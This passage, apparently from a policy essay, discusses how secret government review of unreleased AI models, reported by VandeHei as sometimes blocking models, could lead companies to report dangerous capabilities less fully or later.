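Telling the government carried risks, however. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the government's approach to cryptography. If a company reports a dangerous ability, officials may therefore ask it to stop the research or delay its next product. If they often respond that way, and in secret, the next company to make such a discovery will have a reason to describe it less fully or to report it only after finishing the work.
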